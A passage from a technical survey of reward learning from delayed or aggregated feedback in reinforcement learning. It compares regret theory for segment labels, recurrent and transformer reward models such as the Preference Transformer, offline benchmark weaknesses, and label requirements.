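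It is less clear that step rewards get harder to learn as bags lengthen. On Ant, the Transformer's squared error in predicting bag rewards, summed over a trajectory, rose from 0.078 with 5-step bags to 6.195 with one bag per episode. But this error would rise even if the error on each step stayed the same size, because step errors add up within a bag before being squared. The error divided by the square of the bag length was highest for 5-step bags and roughly flat from 25 steps upwards. Neither figure measures the error on single steps, but Tang and colleagues show one Hopper trajectory in which the predicted rewards follow the true ones closely.

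These experiments provide little evidence about memory. As in the episodic MuJoCo tests, the hidden rewards don't require it, and the comparison leaves out RUDDER and every other recurrent reward model. Removing the bidirectional layer lowered scores, most clearly on Ant and HalfCheetah, but so did removing next-state prediction, which is unrelated to remembering the past.

### Why more segments barely help with sum labels

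Du and colleagues ask how much the number of segments should affect an efficient learner's *regret*, the expected return it loses over $K$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Each episode has $H$ steps divided into $m$ equal segments, and the rewards are Markovian, with values between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

With sum labels, the number of segments $m$ hardly matters. For a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions whose transition rule the agent knows, their algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $SA\sqrt{HK}$, with $m$ appearing only inside a logarithm. No algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{SAHK}$. Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to large problems in which the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, where the upper and lower bounds match at $d\sqrt{HK}$, apart from logarithms.

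A simple case shows why. Suppose every step earns the same unknown reward $r$, plus random noise with a variance of 1. A segment of $L = H/m$ steps has a total that averages $Lr$, with a variance of $L$. Dividing the label by $L$ gives an estimate of $r$ with a variance of $1/L$, and averaging the $m$ estimates from one episode gives

$$\frac{1}{mL} = \frac{1}{H},$$

whatever the value of $m$. Shorter segments provide more labels, but each one carries less information. The agent only needs to predict the totals of whole episodes to choose between policies, so it doesn't benefit from knowing exactly where in an episode the reward fell.

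The calculation assumes that noise accumulates with each step. If a rater's error were instead the same size for segments of any length, the variance would be proportional to $m/H^2$, and one label for the whole episode would be best.

Du and colleagues' result may be consistent with the drop in uniform credit's score on HalfCheetah, because it describes learners that make the best use of their labels over a long run. The bound also includes a start-up term proportional to $H^5$, which would be much larger than the other terms in episodes of 1,000 steps. With limited data, many sets of step rewards also fit a neural network's labels, and shorter segments reduce that ambiguity. Du and colleagues' experiment with sum labels used only 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes, and the regret was almost flat, with a slight fall for large $m$.

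### Why more segments help with yes/no labels

With yes/no labels, the regret bounds contain the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, which shrinks very quickly as $m$, the number of segments per episode, grows. The factor appears because the probability of a yes flattens out at high and low totals. For example, if one policy earns 0.5 points per step and another earns 0.4 over 100-step episodes, their totals are 50 and 40, and both get a yes almost every time.

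| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Chance of a yes at 0.5 per step | Chance of a yes at 0.4 per step | $\sqrt m \exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | almost exactly 100% | almost exactly 100% | 72 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 38.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 92.4% | 88.1% | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 62.2% | 59.9% | 12.8 |

With one label per episode, both policies get a thumbs up almost every time, so the agent can't tell which is better. With 5-step segments, the difference between the policies is visible. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret for their feature-based setting, and the last column shows how the number of segments affects that bound when $r_{\max} = 0.5$. Du and colleagues prove a nearly identical bound for problems with a table of states and actions.

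Most of the gain comes from the first 20 segments. Going from 10 segments to 20 more than halves the factor, but going from 20 to 50 reduces it by only a quarter and takes two and a half times as many labels. Beyond 50, the factor rises slightly. The 72 billion isn't a forecast of what an agent would lose, because the limit only takes effect after an enormous number of episodes. Until then, an agent with one label per episode learns almost nothing.

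Du and colleagues ran their experiment with the same episode length and maximum reward as in the table, using 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes. Regret fell rapidly as $m$ rose. Liu and colleagues also saw a substantial fall, but their experiment is a weak test of the exponential effect because an episode can earn at most 2.4 points, which makes the exponential factor only 3.3 even with a single segment.

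Large totals are a problem because the formula is flat there. If raters judged each segment against what is normal for the task, the totals would stay near zero, where the formula is steep. Comparing two segments has a similar advantage because the answer depends on the difference between their totals.

Liu and colleagues also consider segments of unequal length. Each segment adds a term of roughly $\exp(\ell r_{\max})$ to their bound, where $\ell$ is the segment's length, so one long segment can outweigh several short ones. With $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the terms for two segments of 10 steps sum to about 297, while those for segments of 15 and 5 steps sum to about 1,820. Equal lengths are therefore best under this analysis, and they also gave the lowest regret in the experiments. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments.

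All of this assumes rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Neither paper bounds the regret of an agent that also has to learn what to remember.

### One outcome a day

*Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) studies HeartSteps, a phone app that decides five times a day whether to send the user a suggestion to be active. The reward is the user's commitment to being active, observed once at the end of the day, so each day's five decisions naturally form a bag. All five affect the reward, which needn't be a sum of five separate effects.

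Gao and colleagues leave the reward at the end of the day and build the memory into the state. They start with a causal graph, drawn up by experts, that shows which variables influence which. In their example, a suggestion affects the day's reward only through two quick responses. One is the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes, and the other feeds into a second variable that the app records at the end of the day. Both end-of-day variables also depend on their values the day before.

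At each decision, the state contains yesterday's reward, yesterday's value of the other end-of-day variable, both quick responses to each of today's earlier decisions, and the current context (the user's circumstances). The state is *sufficient*, which means that given the state and the agent's action, nothing else in the history helps predict later rewards. The state leaves out past suggestions because they affect later rewards only through the quick responses.

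At the third decision of the day, the state holds yesterday's two end-of-day values, four responses and the context. The state grows until the evening, and overnight everything drops out except the new end-of-day values. A memory has to carry those two values into a new bag, just as it has to carry a "has key" flag in the key-and-treasure task.

The state's contents change from one decision to the next, so Gao and colleagues treat the day as a repeating cycle of five different decisions. Standard methods for learning Q-values still work in this form, and the discount on future rewards can vary within the day.

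Other choices of state would also make the problem Markovian, including one that keeps yesterday's values and today's earlier actions but drops the responses and the context. Gao and colleagues prove that their sufficient state allows the highest achievable value among all such choices. The step count shows whether the user went for a walk, which a record of the app's suggestion doesn't.

The approach depends on experts drawing a good graph. It suits a day of five decisions better than an episode of 1,000 steps because the list grows with every decision. Gao and colleagues tested it on simulated versions of the programme built from clinical trial data, and report that it was robust to errors in the graph's assumptions.

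## Do transformers model history better than recurrent networks?

HeartSteps makes five decisions a day, so its designers could list by hand what information the app has to store. Over hundreds of steps, a network has to learn what to store. An LSTM updates a fixed-size summary of the past at every step, while a transformer keeps a record of each step that any later step can use.

By design, transformers are better suited to long gaps, and a transformer reward model trained on human comparisons scored higher than an LSTM on three families of simulated tasks. But those scores are weak evidence of better memory, because when other researchers re-ran the one-step baseline on two of the three families, it did at least as well as the transformer on average.

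### A summary or a record

If the agent in the key-and-treasure task picks up the key at step 5 and reaches the treasure at step 95, an LSTM has to keep the pickup in its hidden state through 90 updates. During training, the error at the treasure also has to travel back through those updates to change what the network stores at step 5. Gates help, but the survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) still lists forgetting and poor handling of long contexts as weaknesses of recurrent networks.

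A transformer connects the two steps directly. As in the Reward Bag Transformer, the output for step $t$ is a weighted average over steps, and the weight on step $\ell$ is proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_\ell)$, omitting a scaling factor. (The key vector $k_\ell$ is unrelated to the key in the task.) With *causal masking*, the average includes only step $t$ and earlier steps. Attention alone does not account for order, so the network also adds a position code to each step.

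The number of other steps matters here, but the distance between the key and the treasure doesn't. Suppose the treasure step has a score $q_t \cdot k_\ell$ of 5 with the step where the agent took the key and 0 with every other step. The key step gets 61% of the attention among 95 steps but only 13% among 1,000, so the network would have to learn a larger score.

A transformer trains faster than an LSTM because it computes the outputs for all the steps in a clip at once, whereas an LSTM needs each hidden state before it can compute the next. But the transformer compares every step with every earlier one, so a clip of 100 steps has 5,050 pairs to compare, counting each step with itself, and a clip of 1,000 steps has 500,500. In practice, transformers therefore read a limited window and lose anything before it, while an LSTM could in principle retain information about the key for the whole episode.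 Agarwal and colleagues describe one compromise, Transformer-XL, which passes information from one window to the next.

Early and colleagues preferred LSTMs because a transformer has no hidden state to carry forward. The agent's policy can also take the LSTM's hidden state as an extra input. They based their preference on how well the design fits the problem and did not test a transformer. Their navigation episodes were also too short to provide much evidence about the long gaps where a transformer should help most.

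State-space models, a newer family of networks, carry a fixed-size state forward like recurrent networks, but their update rule is simple enough that training can process many steps in parallel, as with transformers. The studies described next compare transformers only with LSTMs and feedforward networks.

### A transformer trained on returns

Three years before Early and colleagues published their LSTMs, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer on episode returns. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who analysed segment labels.) Like Early and colleagues' instance-space LSTMs, their model outputs a reward at every step and learns to make the rewards add up to the return. The reward for step $t$ is

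$$\hat r_t = z_t\,(w \cdot h_t) + b,$$

where $h_t$ is the transformer's output for the step, $z_t$ is a learned importance between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters.

The model uses causal masking for a reason specific to reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when high rewards follow it, and they leave out earlier rewards because an action can't change the past. Without masking, the reward at step 10 could depend on what the agent does at step 50, and the method would leave out a reward that the later action affected.

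Liu and colleagues also correct for errors in the reward model. They credit every action in the episode with the difference between the true and predicted returns, so a poor model doesn't bias the training. RUDDER's extra reward at the end of the episode has the same purpose.

Experiments tested the method with PPO on simulated robots that received only the episode's return. After 5 million steps, the method scored 3,217 on Walker2d, against 266 for PPO trained directly on the return, and 1,462 against 437 on Hopper. On Humanoid-Standup it scored 82,579, below the published results of about 96,000 for the cross-entropy method, which searches over policies without using step rewards. Giving PPO a policy with its own LSTM didn't help it learn from the delayed return.

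On Walker2d, Liu and colleagues also replaced the transformer with an LSTM and with a feedforward network that scores each step alone. The transformer had the best learning curve, and all three beat plain PPO. They suggest that a transformer is easier to train than an LSTM. The comparison doesn't isolate the type of memory, because only the transformer had the importance weights $z_t$, while the other two networks averaged their outputs. Like the other episodic MuJoCo tests, the task doesn't require memory, so any real advantage of the transformer would have to come from easier training.

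### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a transformer on comparisons between clips and used human labels. They question two assumptions behind the usual model of comparisons. One is that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The other is that every step counts equally, when people who watch a video tend to give more weight to striking moments. For a clip of $H$ steps, they keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

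$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t.$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on all the steps up to $t$, while the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip, including steps after $t$.

The network has two parts. The first is a causal transformer with one layer and four attention heads, which turns each step into a vector $x_t$ that reflects the clip so far. The second is the *preference attention layer*. It computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a single number $\hat r_t$ from each $x_t$, and it has no causal mask. Each step $i$ spreads a total attention of 1 over the whole clip, and the weight of step $t$ is the average attention it receives:

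$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} \exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so $S$ is a weighted average of the rewards. If all the weights are equal and $\hat r_t$ does not depend on the past, the model reduces to the standard one, apart from a constant scale.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$-\big[\,y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y)\log\big(1 - P(1 \succ 2)\big)\big],$$

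where $P(1 \succ 2)$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip, and $y$ is 1 if they do, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they have no preference. If the model gives the first clip a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11 when the person agrees and 2.30 when they don't.

The agent's reward at each step is $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, and the network computes it from the latest 100 steps. The Reward Bag Transformer ends in a similar layer but uses the mixed output as its reward, so later steps can influence it. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using the value before mixing.

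If the weights are dropped when training the agent, it maximises something other than the score that explained the labels. Take an invented clip of four steps with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 5 and weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Its weighted score is 3.8. A second clip earns 2.5 at every step, so its weighted score is 2.5 for any weights that sum to 1. The model predicts that people prefer the first clip, but an agent that adds up the rewards prefers the second, because its total is 10 and the first clip's is 8. Kim and colleagues list using the weights in agent training as future work.

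### Scores with human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues tested the models with *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. They used implicit Q-learning (IQL) to train a policy that took only the current state as input. The three families of tasks were navigating a maze with a four-legged robot (AntMaze), running with the Hopper and Walker2d robots, and lifting a cube or moving a can with a robot arm. Each family had four datasets.

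Kim and colleagues made the human labels themselves by comparing pairs of 3-second, 100-step clips. In the scripted labels, the preferred clip was the one with the higher total of the benchmark's own reward. The one-step baseline was a small feedforward network, and the LSTM was Early and colleagues' CSC model, retrained on comparisons. Both baselines summed their rewards without weights.

The table gives averages over the four datasets in each family. In the first two families, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The robot-arm scores are success rates in percent.

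| Task family | Comparisons per dataset | Labels | True task reward | One-step network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 100 or 1,000 | Human | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| AntMaze | 100 or 1,000 | Scripted | 59 | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Running robots | 100 or 500 | Human | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Running robots | 100 or 500 | Scripted | 84 | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | 100 or 500 | Human | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |
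| Robot arm | 100 or 500 | Scripted | 79 | 77 | 73 | 78 |

With human labels, the transformer has the highest average in every task family, but its lead is large only on AntMaze, where it scored about twice as high as either baseline. On the hardest maze dataset, the LSTM scored 0, the one-step network 6 and the transformer 20, compared with 44 for the true reward. For the running robots, most of the transformer's lead over the one-step network comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where the one-step network scored 12 (with a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs) and the transformer scored 85. Without this dataset, the one-step network averages 79 and the transformer 83.

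The LSTM did not consistently beat the one-step network. With human labels, it did better on the first two families and worse on the robot arm.

The transformer's advantage on AntMaze doesn't have to come from remembering something the labels depend on. The scripted labels come from a Markovian reward, which a one-step network can represent, yet the transformer still scored 50 against 26 on them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the transformer using the history to produce a reward that is easier for an agent to learn from. They did not test an LSTM with importance weights or a transformer without them, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the lead over the LSTM comes from attention and how much from the weights.

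Human and scripted labels often disagreed. In one pair of maze clips, the scripted label favoured the robot closer to the goal, although it had flipped over, while the person preferred the other robot. Kim and colleagues say that most datasets took at most 10 minutes to label, including some with 500 comparisons. That leaves at most 1.2 seconds for each pair of 3-second clips, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

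The task that comes closest to needing memory is a double backflip by the Hopper robot, because a person judging it has to count the rotations. Kim and colleagues trained agents on this task by letting them act in the simulator. With 300 human comparisons, the agent trained on the transformer's reward learned the double backflip, but the one trained on a one-step reward did not. According to their project page, the second agent struggled to land. They show videos but no scores over repeated runs, and they did not test an LSTM on this task.

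### Re-running the one-step baseline

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained their own one-step reward model on Kim and colleagues' human labels for the running robots and the robot arm. They used the same offline algorithm, took more care over tuning the reward model, and added a form of data augmentation that trains on random sections of each clip. These are the averages over the four datasets in each family:

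| Task family | True task reward | One-step, original run | One-step, re-run | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots | 84 | 62 | 88 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 80 | 69 | 75 |

The re-run one-step model scored higher than the transformer on five of the eight datasets. Most of the change on the running robots comes from Hopper, where the one-step score rose from 12 to 70 on one dataset and from 58 to 103 on the other.

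This comparison favours the one-step model in some ways. Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer and LSTM scores from Kim and colleagues and did not give those models the same tuning. Their augmentation also doesn't suit a model with memory, since cutting off the start of a clip removes history the model is supposed to use. They used five runs where Kim and colleagues used eight, and the scores on Hopper varied a lot. The table also leaves out AntMaze, where the transformer's lead was largest, so the comparison doesn't test that result.

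Still, training the one-step model differently shifted its average on the running robots by 25 points, more than the original gap between it and the transformer. Hejna and Sadigh also showed that agents did worse when the reward model trained for too few or too many steps. Such settings could easily cause a 10-point gap between two designs.

The system with the transformer is also the largest. Hejna and Sadigh count about 2.9 million parameters for the whole system with the Preference Transformer, 509,000 with the LSTM and 348,000 with the one-step model.

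### Why offline scores say little about the reward

An agent can score well on these benchmarks even if its reward model is poor. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because the agent has no way to find out what happens elsewhere. IQL trains its policy to copy the recorded actions, with a weight on each action of the form

$$\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big),$$

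where $V(s)$ estimates the value of the state, $Q(s,a)$ estimates the value of taking action $a$ there, and $\beta$ is a setting. Actions that look better than usual get more weight. Now suppose that the reward is the same number at every step and episodes never end. Every state and action then has the same value, every weight is 1, and the agent simply imitates the data.

Half of each "medium-expert" dataset consists of expert recordings, so an agent can score well by imitating them. On Walker2d medium-expert, the three reward models trained on human labels scored between 108 and 110, and the true reward scored 108, so this dataset isn't useful for comparing them. The running robots' episodes also end when the robot falls, so even a constant positive reward teaches the agent to stay upright.

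Other results in Hejna and Sadigh's comparison show the same weakness. One baseline fits a linear reward to random combinations of the state and action variables. With this crude reward, the agent lifted the cube in 97% of attempts on one dataset, compared with 92% for the Preference Transformer, and scored 85 against 69 on one of the Hopper datasets. The reward does matter on some datasets, since the same baseline scored 10 on Walker2d medium-replay, where the transformer scored 71.

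Training on a learned reward sometimes gives a higher score than training on the true one. On Hopper medium-expert, the re-run one-step model scored 103, while the true reward scored 74 with a standard deviation of 41. No model can be more accurate than the reward that defines the score, so accuracy can't explain this result. A learned reward may be easier to learn from, or the difference may be partly luck.

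A run with a constant or random reward would show how much of each score comes from the data alone. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Hejna and Sadigh include one in their main comparisons. Early and colleagues could avoid the problem by checking each step's reward against their oracle, but this isn't possible with human labels, which don't include a true reward for each step.

Labels from more people would at least remove the dependence on a few researchers' judgements. Kim and colleagues labelled their own data because crowdsourced labels can be noisy, and they left testing with crowd workers to others. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides an annotation platform, large sets of crowdsourced labels and standard implementations of offline methods, which make such tests easier.

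### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

Some methods train the agent on comparisons directly, without fitting a reward model of any kind. Hejna and Sadigh developed one, *inverse preference learning*. They use the fact that for a fixed policy, the Q-values already determine the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. If an action has a Q-value of 10 and the discounted value of the next state is 9, the implied reward is 1. They put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the Q-network on the comparisons. A penalty on large implied rewards is essential, because comparisons can't fix the overall level of the reward. Without it, the score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 74 to 10.

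With the human labels, this method averaged 79 on both the running robots and the robot arm. That is slightly worse than the Preference Transformer on the running robots and slightly better on the arm, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The implied reward depends only on the current state and action, so this method has no memory either.

An et al. (2023), in *Direct Preference-Based Policy Optimization Without Reward Modeling*, train a scoring function that ranks policies by how well they fit human preferences. They report that the method matches or beats earlier ones on human labels. On tasks with many variables to control, it also beat offline algorithms trained on the true reward, which is another reason not to treat task scores as a measure of reward accuracy.

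*Decision Transformer* (2021) uses a transformer as the policy and learns neither a reward function nor Q-values. The user gives it a target return, which falls by the reward received at each step. Because it needs rewards, it can't replace a reward model when the only labels are comparisons.

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) is a more recent method that lets the agent act in the environment. Several judges compare each pair of segments, and the method converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return. If 30 of 50 judges prefer the first segment, the estimate is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The policy update then makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely, in proportion to the difference.

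They assume that a judge's verdict reflects both the rewards in the segment and a guess at how well the agent will do afterwards. Verdicts on short segments depend heavily on the guess, but longer segments allow fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In their experiments, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judges could watch.

On three simulated robots with episodes of up to about 1,000 steps, SP3O beat three other methods without reward models at the longest episode length, for at least one choice of segment length. The labels were simulated, and Assmus and colleagues did not compare SP3O with any method that has a reward model. Their method also needs a very large number of judgements. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, their settings give 2,250 pairs per policy update. With 50 judgements per pair and 100 updates, that makes about 11 million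 judgements, while Kim and colleagues used at most 1,000 comparisons per dataset.

Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs feedback throughout training. To reduce how much it needs, they suggest training a Preference Transformer or an LSTM to predict the judges' answers, though this would bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

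## How many labels do these models need, and how reliably do they train?

No published study appears to measure how many labels a recurrent reward model needs compared with a one-step model. It probably needs more, because it has to learn what to remember as well as what to reward. Early and colleagues trained their models on thousands of exact returns, and many runs still failed on the longest task.

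### Counting the unknowns

In a small task with 10 states and 5 actions, a one-step reward model is a table of 50 unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. Each episode return gives one linear equation in these rewards. If the labels are exact, 50 episodes can be enough to solve for them, provided the agent behaves differently in each. Repeating the same episode adds no new equation.

A memory with two states, such as "no key" and "key", doubles the number of unknown rewards to 100, because each pair can earn a different reward in each memory state. The model also needs an update rule that gives the next memory state for each of the 100 combinations of memory state and pair, and there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible rules. Once the rule is fixed, the equations are linear again, because the rule determines how many steps of each episode fall into each combination. So besides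 solving a system of equations, as the one-step model does, the model with memory has to find the right rule.

With exact returns, a few hundred labels might be enough to rule out the wrong rules, because each return carries a lot of information. Finding the right rule is harder, because an LSTM can't try every rule. It adjusts one rule gradually and may settle on a bad one.

Comparisons carry much less information. An answer of "first" or "second" gives at most one bit, so 100 comparisons give at most 100 bits. Specifying an arbitrary update rule takes about 100 bits, which leaves none to specify the rewards. But useful rules are usually far simpler. The key rule, for example, changes the memory in only one zone.

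### Guarantees for one total per episode

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, turn the equations into a learning algorithm. They assume a finite table of states and actions and Markovian rewards between 0 and 1. After each episode, the agent sees the total reward and the list of pairs it visited. If $n_k(p)$ is the number of visits to pair $p$ in episode $k$ and $G_k$ is the total, the estimated rewards minimise

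$$\sum_{k}\Big(\sum_{p} n_k(p)\,r(p) - G_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_p r(p)^2.$$

The last term keeps the estimate stable while there are too few episodes to determine every reward. The estimate uses the visits that happened, so the agent doesn't need to know how the environment moves from state to state.

The agent also has to explore. One algorithm picks the policy with the highest plausible return given the data, but finding that policy is computationally hard. The practical alternative, *Thompson sampling*, adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where there is less data, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards.

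The regret of each algorithm grows with the square root of the number of episodes $K$. The agent can lose at most $H$ points in an episode of $H$ steps, so a regret bound is informative only once it drops below $HK$. The table shows when that happens for the example task with $H = 50$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column covers the case where the agent can also see a two-state memory, which doubles the number of states.

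| Feedback and algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes, no memory | Episodes, visible memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step, unknown transitions, best possible | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 50 | 100 |
| Episode total, known transitions, hard to compute | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Episode total, known transitions, Thompson sampling | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ | 125,000 | 1 million |
| Episode total, unknown transitions, Thompson sampling | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ | 62.5 million | 1 billion |

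These figures are worst-case guarantees for particular algorithms, not estimates of what a learner needs. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether the extra factors are necessary, and Du and colleagues have since proved a bound for known transitions that is lower by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, apart from a start-up term. Still, when the labels are totals, even a memory that the agent can see multiplies the number of episodes in these guarantees by 4 to 16.

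An agent could also skip estimating rewards and make every action in a high-scoring episode more likely. Efroni and colleagues warn that when exploration is difficult, the number of episodes this takes can grow exponentially with episode length.

Later theory extends these results but still assumes that the label is a sum over state-action pairs. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) replaces the table with known features and retains the $\sqrt{K}$ growth. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) allows the losses to change adversarially between episodes. When transitions are known, its algorithm's regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, which the paper proves is optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) aims for regret that grows more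 slowly than $\sqrt{K}$ when the losses are random instead of adversarial.

### Guarantees for one yes or no per episode

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent whose only feedback is whether each episode was good or bad. The probability that an episode is labeled good is the logistic function of $w \cdot \phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of $d$ features of the whole trajectory $\tau$ and $w$ holds unknown weights. The features can describe the order of events, so the reward needn't be Markovian.

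However, the theory covers only learning the $d$ weights, so the agent has to know the features beforehand. In the key-and-treasure task, one useful feature would be the number of steps in the treasure zone after taking the key. A designer who can write that feature has already worked out what to remember, which is the problem a recurrent reward model is supposed to solve.

Their general algorithm has regret proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ episodes, but it may be too slow to run. A faster version has regret that grows as $N^{2/3}$, and it requires features that are sums over steps and policies that can explore every direction of the feature space. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt{N}$ is 1,000 and $N^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

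The general bound includes a very large term, $\sqrt{\kappa d}\,d^3\sqrt N$, where $\kappa$ is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the size of the weights. With 50 features, the bound is tighter than the trivial limit of one lost success per episode only after more than 3 trillion episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This is probably due more to a loose analysis than to the difficulty of the problem.

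With yes/no labels, the best policy can depend on history even if the features are sums over steps. Suppose the last step offers a safe action worth 0 points and a gamble that wins or loses 3 points with equal probability. If the agent has 2 points so far, the safe action gives an 88% chance of a yes and the gamble gives 63%. If it has −2 points, the safe action gives 12% and the gamble gives 37%. The agent should gamble only when its score is below zero, so the policy must take the score so far into account.

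### Guarantees when the memory is unknown

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the problem of learning a memory. In its framework, feedback depends on an internal state that the agent never sees, such as the mood of the person judging. The agent could treat the entire history as its state, but with 50 state-action pairs there are already about $10^{17}$ possible ten-step histories. The paper gives algorithms that avoid this growth in the part of the regret that comes from learning the environment. The rest of the regret depends on how often feedback arrives and on two measures of how varied the candidate reward models are. No one can calculate a label count for an LSTM from this bound without first working out those two measures for it.

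They illustrate the value of intermediate feedback with a combination lock that clicks at each digit only if every digit so far is correct. Suppose the lock has four digits with ten options each and always clicks when it should. An agent that hears the clicks can find the combination one digit at a time, in at most 40 attempts. An agent that only learns whether the lock opened may need 10,000. Reporting the total number of clicks at the end would be as useful as the separate clicks, because the total shows how many leading digits were correct. The second agent is therefore slowed more by how little information it gets than by the delay in getting it.

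### The data behind the recurrent models

Early and colleagues used 5,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of the four navigation tasks, and labelled each episode with its exact return. They trained on 80% of the bags in their toy problems, and the same split here would leave 4,000 training labels per task. Based on the published layer sizes, the one-step network and the CSC model each have roughly 5,000 weights. The memory adds only a few hundred weights, which doesn't account for most of the extra difficulty.

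They kept the returns varied by sorting the random episodes into groups and discarding any episode whose group was already full.

| Task | Basis for the groups | Limit per group |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Steps in the treasure zone before and after the reward changes sign | 10 |
| Moving | Steps in the treasure zone | 250 |
| Key | No key; key but no treasure; treasure after the key | 1,250; 1,250; 2,500 |
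| Charger | Steps in the treasure zone and average charge during them | 10 |

The count of 5,000 therefore leaves out some of the work. On most of the tasks, the sorting uses exactly the information that the reward model has to discover, such as whether the agent held the key. A program can check this automatically, but human raters would have to watch the discarded episodes too.

The Lunar Lander data are even harder to reproduce in practice. The 9,762 episodes came from a bank of 12,000 that agents generated while training on the true reward, which a real project wouldn't have. Early and colleagues concede that this may seem backwards, but argue that it tests whether the models can learn from purposeful behaviour. They suggest alternating between training the reward model and training the agent, so that each improves the other's data, but leave this to future work.

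### The missing comparison

Early and colleagues also leave the effect of scarce labels to future work. Kim and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 comparisons but didn't vary the number within a dataset. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*, trained a one-step network, an LSTM and two transformers on the same 100 human comparisons per task. They report that their own transformer, which processes states and actions separately before combining them, did best. A ranking at one label count can't show whether a model with memory needs 200 labels or 20,000 to overtake a one-step model.

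On Toggle Switch, a toy problem where one-step rewards are enough, the embedding-space LSTM had a return error of 0.008. The instance-space LSTM had a return error of 0.062, with a standard error of 0.058. Ten runs would produce that mean and standard error if nine had errors near 0.004 and one had an error of about 0.6. With 4,000 training bags of 10 to 20 instances, the unneeded memory apparently did little harm in most runs. These results don't show whether that would hold with 100 bags.

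### Swapped labels

To imitate unreliable raters, Early and colleagues swapped return labels between episodes. This keeps the distribution of labels the same and never produces an impossible return. They raised the share of swapped labels from 0 to 50% and trained three times at each level on the navigation tasks. They left out Lunar Lander because training took too long.

The CSC model remained the most accurate in most cases. On seven of the eight measures (return error and reward error on four tasks), it did better than the one-step network trained on clean labels until at least 30% of its own labels were wrong. The exception was reward error on Timer. The one-step network is a weak baseline here because it can't represent the rewards in these tasks.

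Swapping is also a mild kind of error. A swapped label is close to a random draw from all the returns, so if a share $\rho$ of the labels is swapped, an episode with return $G$ gets on average the label

$$(1-\rho)\,G + \rho\,\bar G,$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return. With $\rho = 0.3$ and an average of 2, an episode worth 10 gets 7.6 on average. A model that fits these averages shrinks every step reward by 30% and adds the same small amount to each step. In episodes of fixed length, that doesn't change which policy is best. A rater who always gives too much weight to the ending makes a consistent error, which more labels won't average out.

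### Runs that got stuck

On Lunar Lander, the LSTM models often stopped improving at a return error of about 2.1 (about 145 points per episode), although some whose error fell below this then improved rapidly. The one-step network's error never fell below 2.1, so the LSTMs that stopped there were hardly better than a model without memory.

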